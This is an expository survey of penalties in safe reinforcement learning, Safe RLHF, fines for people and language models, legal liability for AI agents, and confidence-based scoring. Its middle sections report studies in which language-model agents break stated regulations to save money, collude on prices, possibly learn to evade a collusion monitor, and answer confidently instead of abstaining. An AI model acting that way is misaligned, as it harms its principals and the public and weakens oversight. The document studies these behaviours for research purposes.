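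Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result that leads to the same threshold. It concerns an opponent who picks λ between 0 and Λ to make the agent's score as low as possible. The opponent picks Λ whenever the cost is over budget and 0 whenever it is under, which is the same as subtracting Λ times the excess from the score. They show that this game has the same solution as the constrained problem if some policy's cost is strictly below the budget and the range of λ includes an optimal multiplier. Setting Λ slightly above λ* is safer, because at exactly λ* a policy that goes over budget can tie with the best permitted one. An algorithm that copied this opponent would switch λ between its two extremes, a pattern that Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call "bang-bang".

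A designer can find a sufficient weight without solving the whole problem. If the agent can mix policies at random, then

λ* ≤ (highest possible return − return of a cautious policy)/(budget the cautious policy leaves unused).

A robot that never crosses earns 100 and leaves all 4 units of the budget unused. The highest possible return is 150, so the bound is 50/4 = 12.5, about twice the true value of 6. The bound is useless when the budget is zero, because no policy can leave any of it unused. In some problems with a zero budget, such as the speeding robot whose accident risk was s², no finite penalty is enough.

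### Overshoot and oscillation

The trace above used a small step size. With η at 2, λ jumps from 0 to 12 after the first round, drops to 4, rises to 8, and then alternates between 4 and 8 forever. The robot then alternates between six crossings and two, so it meets the budget of four on average but exceeds it every second round.

Oscillation can also occur with small steps, because a neural network needs many updates to respond to a new penalty. Suppose each round of training moves the robot only a quarter of the way toward its best number of crossings, and η is 0.5 again. The multiplier passes 6 in round 3, when the robot still crosses eight times. The cost is over budget, so the multiplier keeps rising, to 9.6. The robot then cuts its crossings to 2.3, well below what the budget allows.

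*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats. The standard update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and it tends to overshoot when the system responds slowly. The paper adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising. The three terms form a PID controller. The next table compares the standard update on the slow robot with an update that also increases λ by the latest excess.

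| Round | Crossings, standard update | Crossings, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The proportional term reduces the total excess over the first six rounds from 19 crossings to 13 and nearly eliminates the overshoot. In one of Stooke and colleagues' simulated tasks, the standard method's cost swung above and below the limit throughout training, and the PID version damped the swings.

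Later results with PID are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) finds that when a task has several constraints, each with its own multiplier, PID is fairly stable only within a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a different controller, designed to cancel disturbances. In the best cases, this controller reduced violations by 74 percent and average costs by 67 percent.

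Other researchers add a quadratic penalty to the multiplier, which is called the augmented Lagrangian method. The quadratic part responds at once to any excess, and λ gradually supplies the rest of the penalty, so the agent can meet the limit exactly without a very large weight. Suppose the robot responds fully in each round, ρ is 5, and λ rises by five times the excess. The crossings then go from 5 to 4.17 to 4.03 in three rounds. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines this method with a more flexible kind of policy, and the resulting policy met its safety limits on every task tested.

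The right size for a correction also depends on how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, therefore use an effective multiplier of

λ + αw × excess,

where α sets the strength of the correction and w is one divided by the squared slope of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters. Where the slope is steep, a small change in the policy is enough and a large one would overshoot, so w is small. Where the slope is shallow, w is large. The extra term disappears once the cost is within budget, so the best policy stays the same. In their experiments, agents returned to safety faster than with earlier methods and kept more of their reward.

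### What a budget permits

The multiplier sets the penalty for violations, and the budget sets how many the agent can make before that penalty starts to rise. A budget of four crossings therefore permits four. This approach is better suited to limiting wear on a robot's motors than to preventing collisions with people.

A budget on the average cost also allows some episodes with very high costs. *Saute RL* reports the spread of costs for a simulated car that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With PID, the average cost per episode was about 14, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. The paper's own method, which lets the agent observe how much of its budget remains, reduced the average to 0.22, and at least 99 percent of episodes had no cost.

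In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested agents that adapt to new tasks from experience without further training. They compared a standard agent with one that also adjusts a multiplier between episodes. In a running task with a hidden speed limit, the agent with the multiplier had a lower average cost but went over budget in 15.8 percent of episodes, compared with 12.3 percent for the standard agent. In a similar task with a different simulated body, the agent with the multiplier went over budget about half as often as the standard agent, but by about twice as much each time, so the average overrun was the same. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting both how often an agent exceeds its budget and by how much.

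Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using a single multiplier for every situation tends to make an agent too cautious in safe situations and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They train a second neural network to give each situation its own multiplier. On its own, this makes oscillation worse, because an error in one situation spreads to similar ones, so they add a quadratic penalty to stabilize the network. The resulting agents were safer and more successful at their tasks than agents trained with existing methods.

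Setting the budget to zero is the obvious way to prohibit violations altogether. Because costs can't be negative, the standard update can then never lower λ. λ stops rising once the robot avoids every violation, but if other people's mistakes make some accidents unavoidable, λ keeps rising until the task reward hardly matters.

### A fixed penalty for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training raises the expected score of the language model's responses. In 2024 Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model that scores how harmful each response is. The algorithm maximizes expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit, and it adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty on harm, during training.

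Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make two changes. They train the cost model on responses labeled safe or unsafe, instead of mainly on comparisons between responses. They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed charge on the excess, like Λ above. They prove that the best policy under this charge exceeds the limit by at most ε if

λ ≥ R_max/ε,

where every reward lies between −R_max and R_max.

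This formula can give a penalty that is too small. Let J* be the return of the best policy within the limit, and let Ĵ and v be the return and the excess of the best policy under the charge. The permitted policy pays nothing, so Ĵ − λv must be at least J*, which gives

v ≤ (Ĵ − J*)/λ.

The two returns can differ by as much as 2R_max, the full range of the rewards, so the general condition is λ ≥ 2R_max/ε, twice the published figure. Pandit and colleagues get the smaller figure by assuming in their proof that J* is at least zero, which their stated conditions don't guarantee.

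Suppose a refusal earns a reward of −1 and does no harm, a harmful answer earns 1 and does 1 unit of harm, and the limit on harm is zero. For an ε of 0.8, the published formula gives a penalty of 1.25. A harmful answer earns 2 more than a refusal and loses only 1.25 to the penalty, so the model always gives it and exceeds the limit by 1. The corrected formula gives a penalty of 2.5, which reduces the excess to zero, as does any penalty above λ*, which is 2 here. The corrected formula is safe, but its penalty can be far larger than necessary, such as 200 for an ε of 0.01.

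In their main experiments, Pandit and colleagues set λ to 20 without using R_max. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, the corrected formula would guarantee only that the excess is at most 1, which is already true because their cost model's score is a probability of harm. The limit also applies to the average score across responses, so with a limit of 0.5, a model could give certainly harmful answers half the time without being penalized.

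The evidence that the method works therefore comes mostly from experiments. Pandit and colleagues compared a multiplier that the training algorithm adjusted between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the adjusted multiplier, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) remained unsafe. With the fixed multiplier, every response scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. Pandit and colleagues blame the unsafe responses on the instability of adjustment, but the fixed multiplier was also at least three times as large, so the comparison can't show whether the instability or the smaller multiplier was responsible.

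A second experiment is more informative because it changes the cost model and the penalty separately. People judged the responses to 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted | 57% | 47% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjusted | 71% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed, on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new cost model alone helped slightly more than the new penalty alone, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The new cost model may help so much because it flags far fewer safe responses as unsafe. On a test set of 1,000 responses, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model, trained on the same data for this comparison, flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and only 22 of the safe ones.

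If false positives occur at rate q, the penalty must exceed g/(p − q). If the cost models gave only a yes-or-no flag, p − q would be 0.09 for the first and 0.94 for the second, so the penalty would have to be about 10.6 times the gain for the first and 1.07 times for the second. Real cost scores are graded, so the actual difference is probably smaller. Still, better detection may have removed much of the need for a larger penalty.

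### How large a multiplier each task tolerates

Kwon and colleagues also measured how large the multiplier can be before agents stop doing their task well. On each of five tasks, they tried eight fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept the final return above 75 percent of the return without a multiplier.

| Task | Largest tolerable multiplier tested |
|---|---|
| Finding a hidden goal in a grid with hidden obstacles | 1 |
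| Steering a simple robot to a goal past unseen hazards | 30 |
| Steering a car to a goal past unseen hazards | 10 |
| Running on two legs under a hidden speed limit | 10 |
| Running on four legs under a hidden speed limit | 30 |

This multiplier acts on a policy after training. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λc), where c is the action's predicted immediate cost, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one action has a predicted cost 1 unit higher than another, a λ of 1 reduces its probability relative to the other action to 37 percent of its original value, and a λ of 10 reduces it to about 1/22,000. The values in the table therefore can't serve as penalties during training.

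Kwon and colleagues had already scaled the costs by how much they vary in each task, so differences in units alone don't explain the range from 1 to 30. The range is only approximate because each value they tested was about three times the one before. Even so, a multiplier of 3 was too large for the grid, while 30 was not too large for the four-legged runner.

Kwon and colleagues used these values as upper limits for the multiplier that their agent adjusts between episodes. In all five tasks, the agent went over budget less often when it adjusted the multiplier than when the multiplier stayed at zero. However, the multiplier starts at zero in each new task, so the agent faces no penalty in its first episode.

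## How people and language models respond to a stated fine

A training penalty changes a program's policy through repeated losses, even if nobody describes the penalty to the program. People and trained language models usually learn of a fine by reading about it before they act. The announcement can change how they see the rule as well as the penalty for breaking it. A fine can therefore reduce compliance, which the inequality pF > g does not account for.

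### The day-care study

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known example in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four were a comparison group and changed nothing.

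Late pickups at the six centers roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed at its new level. There was no such change in the comparison group.

The fine was small next to a monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, but even a small fine should deter slightly more than none. To explain the increase, let M be the cost that a parent attaches to breaking the rule itself, such as guilt toward the teacher. The parent complies if pF + M > g. If announcing the fine lowers M to M′, the fine improves compliance only if

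pF > M − M′.

Suppose keeping a teacher waiting feels as bad as losing 25 shekels, and being able to pay for it reduces that feeling to 5. If the center fines every late parent, a fine of 10 lowers the total deterrent from 25 to 15, and only a fine above 20 would reduce lateness. A penalty above g/p still works as long as M′ isn't negative, so only smaller penalties can backfire in this way.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The centers had never set a penalty, so parents may have feared that repeated lateness would have serious consequences, such as losing the child's place. They learned from the fine that the center would respond mildly. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents would still know that the centers were lenient. The guilt explanation fits this result less well. In the example, removing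 the fine lowers the total deterrent from 15 to 5, so lateness should have risen again unless some of the guilt returned.

Six centers in one city, all charging the same fine, can't show how common the effect is or how large a fine would prevent it. Later field studies had mixed results. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that elderly patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer when local governments faced fines for being slow to take over their care. But Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that video-rental customers returned films more promptly after paying a late fee. Larger fees had larger effects, though the effects soon faded. Late fees were a normal part of renting videos, so those customers may have had little guilt about returning films late that a fee could displace.

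### Prices, sanctions and norms

In Cooter's terms, the centers meant the fine as a sanction for something forbidden, but parents treated it as the price of something allowed. The fine resembled a price because the centers, like a seller, charged everyone the same 10 shekels for each late pickup, regardless of the reason or how often a parent had been late. Courts usually punish deliberate and repeated violations more harshly.

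Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* also advises lawmakers to set a price when they can measure the harm from an act but don't know how much of it people should do, and a sanction when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm from departing from it. A center could easily decide that parents should arrive by four, but it would struggle to put a value on a teacher's lost time, so by this test it needed a sanction. A fine that doubled with each late pickup, or a threat to withdraw the child's place, would have been harder to mistake for a price.

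*Laws and Norms*, by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, explains how an incentive can weaken a norm even when everyone understands the incentive. In their model, people obey a rule because of their own values, material incentives, and what others will think of them. A fine weakens the last motive. Once late parents are fined, a punctual parent may be considerate or may just be saving 10 shekels, so punctuality earns less respect.

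People can also infer from a fine what whoever set it knows. When a day-care center introduces a fine for late pickup, parents might reasonably conclude that many other parents come late, and feel less ashamed of doing the same. But a heavy fine may also deter people by showing them that an act is more harmful than they had thought.

### Language models as purchasing agents

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models for the day-care effect. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days. In the strictest version, the company's lawyers explained in a note that state regulation requires certified suppliers for purchases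 above $1,000.

Breaking the rule saves the company $2,400. The researchers either mentioned no fine or added one of three fines, describing the chance of an audit in words. They assumed a probability for each description for their own analysis.

| Fine | Stated chance of being flagged | Assumed probability | Expected fine | Fine needed to offset $2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely but possible" | 20% | $480 | $12,000 |
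| $4,800 | "Possible" | 50% | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | 80% | $5,760 | $3,000 |

An assistant that only minimized expected cost would break the rule under no fine or the small one, have no preference under the medium fine, and follow the rule under the large one. The next table shows the share of recommendations that followed the rule in the strictest version.

| Model | No fine | $2,400 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
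|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 70% | 93% |
| Average of all twelve | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini behaved much like a cost minimizer when the researchers stated a fine. When they stated none, it always obeyed the rule, even though breaking it would have cost nothing.

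Okamoto and colleagues write that penalty information reduces compliance substantially in all the models, but under this wording five of the twelve stayed at 100 percent throughout. Each figure comes from about 25 trials, so a result of 34 percent is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 54 percent. The drops for Gemini and Gemma are far too large to be due to chance, but GLM's drop and the drops of 4 to 12 points in the remaining four models could be.

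On average across the twelve models, the wording of the rule mattered more than the fine. In a neutral version, the lawyers' note mentioned a regulation covering such purchases but never told the assistant to follow it. Another version added that compliance was optional.

| Wording | No fine | $2,400 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
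| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

The small fine reduced compliance when the models had some sense of obligation and increased it when they had been told they were free to choose. GPT-OSS's compliance, for example, rose from 0 to 74 percent under the optional wording. The formula with M predicts this, because the fine has no sense of obligation to displace when the models are free to choose. However, only the required wording isolates the effect of adding the audit and the fine, because the researchers also changed some of the surrounding text in the other two versions.

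Changing a single word in the regulation greatly changed how often some models complied. With no fine, Grok 4.1 Fast always complied when the regulation "expects" companies to use certified suppliers, but only 8 percent of the time when it "recommends" that they do so.

When an employee added that seven or eight days was too long to wait, compliance under the neutral wording and a small fine fell to 9 percent for GPT-OSS, 8 percent for Mistral Small and zero for the other ten models. An instruction to follow all laws regardless of what users ask restored compliance to 100 percent for Qwen but only to 45 percent for GPT-OSS, and four models stayed at or near zero. In the inequality, this deadline raised the gain from a violation, because no certified supplier could deliver in time. The published results for this test don't include the required wording or the larger fines, so they can't show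 whether a clear command backed by a likely fine would have kept the models compliant.

### Whether the models treated the fine as a price

Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a stated fine turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits, as in the day-care study. But the fine and its likelihood always rise together in their experiment, so it can't separate the effect of a small fine from the effect of learning that an audit is unlikely. A model may take weak enforcement as a sign that the authorities don't care much about the rule, just as Haifa parents may have inferred that the centers were lenient. Researchers could separate these effects by pairing a fine of more than $12,000 with an unlikely audit, which would make obeying cheaper on average while still signaling weak enforcement.

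The best available evidence comes from a test in which an employee mentioned that auditors had just fined another office the full $4,800. Under the neutral wording with no other fine stated, this news raised Gemini's compliance from 45 to 100 percent and Gemma's from 32 to 88. So attaching a sum of money to a violation doesn't alone make these models treat it as permitted. When the lawyers' note also described a small and unlikely fine, the news raised Gemini's compliance from 12 to 80 percent and Grok's from 8 to 92. The models apparently responded to evidence that enforcement was real. But an agent that only minimized cost might have done the same, because a $4,800 fine is twice the saving and would deter it whenever the chance of being fined was above one half.

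If the models treat a fine as a price, they should comply less when it has a commercial name. Gemini's results only partly fit this prediction. At the medium level, it complied 64 percent of the time with a "fine" and 28 percent with a "charge", but 60 percent with a "surcharge" and 48 percent with a "penalty".

Another test suggests that several models calculated poorly. The researchers added a company policy of counting fines as a cost and not letting them override savings when the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying. Meta's staff compared fines with advertising revenue in roughly this way. With a likely fine of $7,200, the assistant should comply under this policy whenever the audit probability is above one third. Yet average compliance fell from 92 to 29 percent, and Gemini and Gemma never complied. They seem to have followed the policy's general emphasis on saving money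 and ignored the comparison it required.

Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave penalty amounts out of the instructions for models like Gemini and Gemma. That might help until the model reads about the penalty elsewhere. The results also support combining a clear command with a large fine that is likely to be imposed, which produced at least 92 percent compliance in every model.

### Fines on models that collude

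In the purchasing experiment, each model made a single recommendation and never saw a fine imposed. In two other 2026 studies, language models managed competing firms in markets that ran for many rounds, and were fined for colluding. The studies reached different results.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two models each ran a firm that made the same two products. In every round the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could collude without communicating by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product. In some markets, monitoring software looked for signs of collusion and applied published sanctions. These started with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of the round's profit, and could end in suspension from the market. Firms that changed their behavior could regain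 good standing.

| Arrangement (90 markets each) | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Markets with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban on collusion | 3.0 | 44% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

The sanctions clearly worked better than the written ban, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under sanctions also received a notice each round describing what the software monitored and how to recover from a penalty. The researchers scored collusion using nearly the same measures that triggered the sanctions, so some firms may have learned to avoid the detector while still restraining competition. The software imposed 427 fines, nearly five per market, so the models didn't simply read the rules and comply.

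*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes firms that set prices instead of quantities. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model sold competing products that cost $1 to make. Full competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a perfect cartel to $1.93. Over 300 rounds, the models charged $1.67 on average. When another copy of the model watched the market and imposed fines, the average price fell only to $1.64, a drop well within the variation between runs. With three firms, the average price was slightly higher with fines than without them.

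These fines were far too small to deter. The researchers had told the model that imposed them to fine as little as possible and to leave profits almost untouched, and with two firms it took about 4 percent of profit. Each firm earned 27.4 per round on average without fines, compared with 22.3 under full competition, so about 18 percent of its profit came from charging more than the competitive price. Even if detection is certain, a fine has to take more than that share to deter. The basic inequality therefore predicts this result, which is weak evidence of how the models would respond to fines of 35 percent or more.

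The two studies also used different models and markets, so the size of the fines may not be the only reason their results differ. Chica and colleagues (2024) varied only the penalty in their experiment. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), they penalized simple learning programs for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and approached zero when the penalty was large. But those programs learned from the penalty by trial and error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and never had to interpret a rule.

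Some models obey a prohibition without a fine. In the price-setting study, GPT-5.4 charged $1.47, the competitive price, when told to maximize profit but avoid collusion. The same instruction led the small DeepSeek model to raise its price to $1.90 and earn less, which suggests that it didn't understand how to compete.

### Making AI agents liable

The purchasing assistants had nothing of their own to lose, because the company would have paid any fine. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should also penalize AI agents directly. The people who deploy an agent can't foresee or monitor all its decisions, just as a store can't watch every employee, so holding only those people liable leaves many harms undeterred. The agent is often the only party that knows what it is about to do. Whatever its goals, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. If it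 would lose more of these resources than it gained from a violation, a competent agent would refrain, even if it weren't conscious and didn't care about the law.

For a fine to work, the agent must own something a court can take and still exist as the same agent when the court takes it. Current AI agents mostly meet neither condition. A program may start dozens of copies of an agent for one task and delete them minutes later. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could escape a sanction on one model by changing 1 percent of its parameters and releasing it under a new name. If the penalty reaches the wrong agent or none, the probability of punishment, p, is close to zero and no fine is large enough.

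Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate that identifies it. The agents in charge would have a strong reason to share the certificate only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste the A-corp's assets or expose it to lawsuits. A-corps that shared it with the wrong agents would run out of money. Over time, they expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, which fines can deter just as they deter ordinary companies.

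The proposal depends on agents weighing penalties competently, which the purchasing experiment gives some reason to doubt. Several models ignored a likely fine worth more than the saving, even under a policy that required them to compare the two. Agents that manage their own assets for years may do better, since those that misjudge penalties would go bankrupt.

A-corps could also be judgment proof, owning too little to pay a fine large enough to deter them. Agents with the same goals could run two A-corps, keep their money and computers in one, and give the risky work to the other, as some companies do with subsidiaries. Courts could make the human owners pay the rest of the fine, but those owners may be unable to control what the agents do.

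## Acts that may or may not be forbidden, and infinite penalties

So far, every agent has known whether its act would break the rule, but often an agent can't be sure. A factory manager may not know whether the law counts warm cooling water as waste, and a warehouse robot may not be able to tell whether the shape ahead is a person or a coat on a hook. When the agent is unsure, the size of the penalty determines how much doubt it will accept and still act.

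### The risk that a penalty tolerates

Let v be the agent's estimate of the probability that its act is a violation, and suppose for now that the enforcer finds every violation. The agent gains g by acting and loses F if the act turns out to be a violation, so it expects g − vF. It acts when

v < g/F.

If releasing the water saves the factory 100 and the fine is 1,000, the factory releases it whenever the manager thinks the chance of a violation is below 10 percent. If the fine is 10,000, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Anyone who sets a finite penalty is therefore, in effect, also choosing how much risk of a violation to tolerate. To limit that risk to r, the penalty must be g/r, where g is the gain from the act.

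If the enforcer catches a fraction p of violations, the penalty has to be g/(pr). The minimum deterrent penalty from the first section, g/p, is the special case in which r is 1. If the enforcer catches one violation in ten, a fine just above 1,000 stops a manager who is certain that the release is illegal. A manager who is 90 percent sure goes ahead, because the expected fine is about 90 and the saving is 100. To stop a manager who sees a 10 percent chance of a violation, the fine has to be 10,000.

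The risk an agent will take that an act is forbidden also depends on how much it gains from the act. If detection is certain and the fine is 1,000, the agent will accept a risk of up to 10 percent to save 100 and up to 50 percent to save 500. A designer who wants the same upper limit on risk for every act has to base the penalty on the largest gain, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary about acts with smaller gains.

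The manager can also ask the regulator before acting. At a 10 percent chance of a violation and a fine of 1,000, the factory does equally well on average whether it releases the water or holds it back. An answer lets it save 100 in the nine out of ten cases where the release is legal, so asking is worth up to 90. If the fine were below 100, the factory would release the water whatever the regulator said, and would have no reason to ask.

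### Scoring answers by confidence

Language models face a similar choice when they are unsure of an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can't lower the score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mainly used this kind of grading.

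They propose telling the model, with each question, that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A wrong answer here plays the part of the violation. A model that is right with probability c expects to score

c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when c is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
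|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39.00 | −19.00 | −4.00 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 9, a model breaks even by answering at a 10 percent risk of error, whereas g/r gives a penalty of 10 for that risk. The penalties differ because a model that answers wrongly doesn't also receive the point for a right answer. Disgorgement lowers the factory's threshold by g for the same reason.

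The confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward, both measured relative to abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Both scales make answering worthwhile when confidence exceeds t.

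Ideally, the penalty would match the harm that a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They argue that grading is fair even with an arbitrary threshold, as long as the model is given the threshold in advance. A fixed penalty in training is less flexible. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that it sets a single threshold, so a user for whom errors do more harm generally needs a retrained or different model.

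### Whether language models apply the threshold

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 1,273 medical questions to eleven models under several stated penalties, and no model ever abstained. The models were wrong between 6 and 36 percent of the time. At a penalty of 25, even a model that is wrong 6 percent of the time loses 0.56 points per question on average. Models did abstain on some harder science questions, and GPT-4o declined 21 percent of them at a penalty of 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models answered almost every question, even when the penalty made it better to abstain on most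 of them.

A model could fail this test because it misjudges its chance of being right or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two causes in twelve versions of small open models. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon then told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so better self-knowledge alone would not have helped them much.

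A designer can instead let an ordinary program make the decision. In Moon's version, the model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. The program adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers and passes on only answers whose adjusted estimate is above the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never produce more answers, but the estimates may still be wrong. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the program scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain.

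### What an infinite penalty does

As the penalty rises, the tolerated risk, g/F, falls toward zero. A large enough finite penalty is usually sufficient to prevent all violations when some policy is certain never to fail. If every option carries some risk, an infinite penalty leaves the agent unable to choose.

Suppose a warehouse robot can stay parked, deliver slowly or deliver fast. Even if it stays parked, there is a tiny chance that someone will trip over it and be injured.

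| Option | Benefit | Chance of injury | Expected payoff, penalty of 1 million | Expected payoff, infinite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 in a billion | −0.001 | −∞ |
| Deliver slowly | 10 | 2 in a billion | 9.998 | −∞ |
| Deliver fast | 12 | 1 in 1,000 | −988 | −∞ |

The robot delivers slowly under the finite penalty, but under the infinite one all three options tie, and would also tie with running someone over on purpose. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this "Pascalian paralysis". If fulfilling a duty also counts as infinitely good, an option that might either fulfill a duty or violate one has an expected value of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

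Absolute priority, which philosophers call lexical priority, avoids the ties. The agent first compares the chances of a violation and considers benefits only when those chances are exactly equal. The robot can now distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation from a certain one, but it still stays parked if parking carries a risk of one in a billion and driving carries a risk of two in a billion. It would stay parked even if the delivery were a heart for transplant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach implausibly fanatical. Some safety research comes close to this approach by defining a safe policy as the one that makes failure as unlikely as possible.

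### Jackson and Smith's argument

Philosophers know this problem from the debate over absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Kant held this view about breaking promises. The best-known argument that absolutists can't handle uncertainty is in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and it has six steps.

1. People often can't tell whether an act is of the forbidden kind, so an absolutist needs a rule for acts that have some probability v of being forbidden.
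2. The rule can't exclude every act with v above zero, because nearly every act has some chance of, say, killing an innocent person. Driving a friend to the airport does.
3. It also can't exclude only acts with v equal to 1, because almost nothing is certain and the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
4. The absolutist therefore needs a threshold between 0 and 1. Above it, no benefit justifies the act, and below it, a large enough benefit does.
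5. Two acts can each fall below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them is a violation exceeds it.
6. The rule then permits each act and forbids doing both. But if each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, doing both should be permissible too.

Their example has two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Under the absolutist theory at issue, it is right to shoot a skier who means to kill, and always wrong to shoot an innocent one who has no idea of the danger. Suppose the threshold is a 5 percent chance of innocence, and each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. The theory permits each shot on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent, so the bystander may not shoot both.

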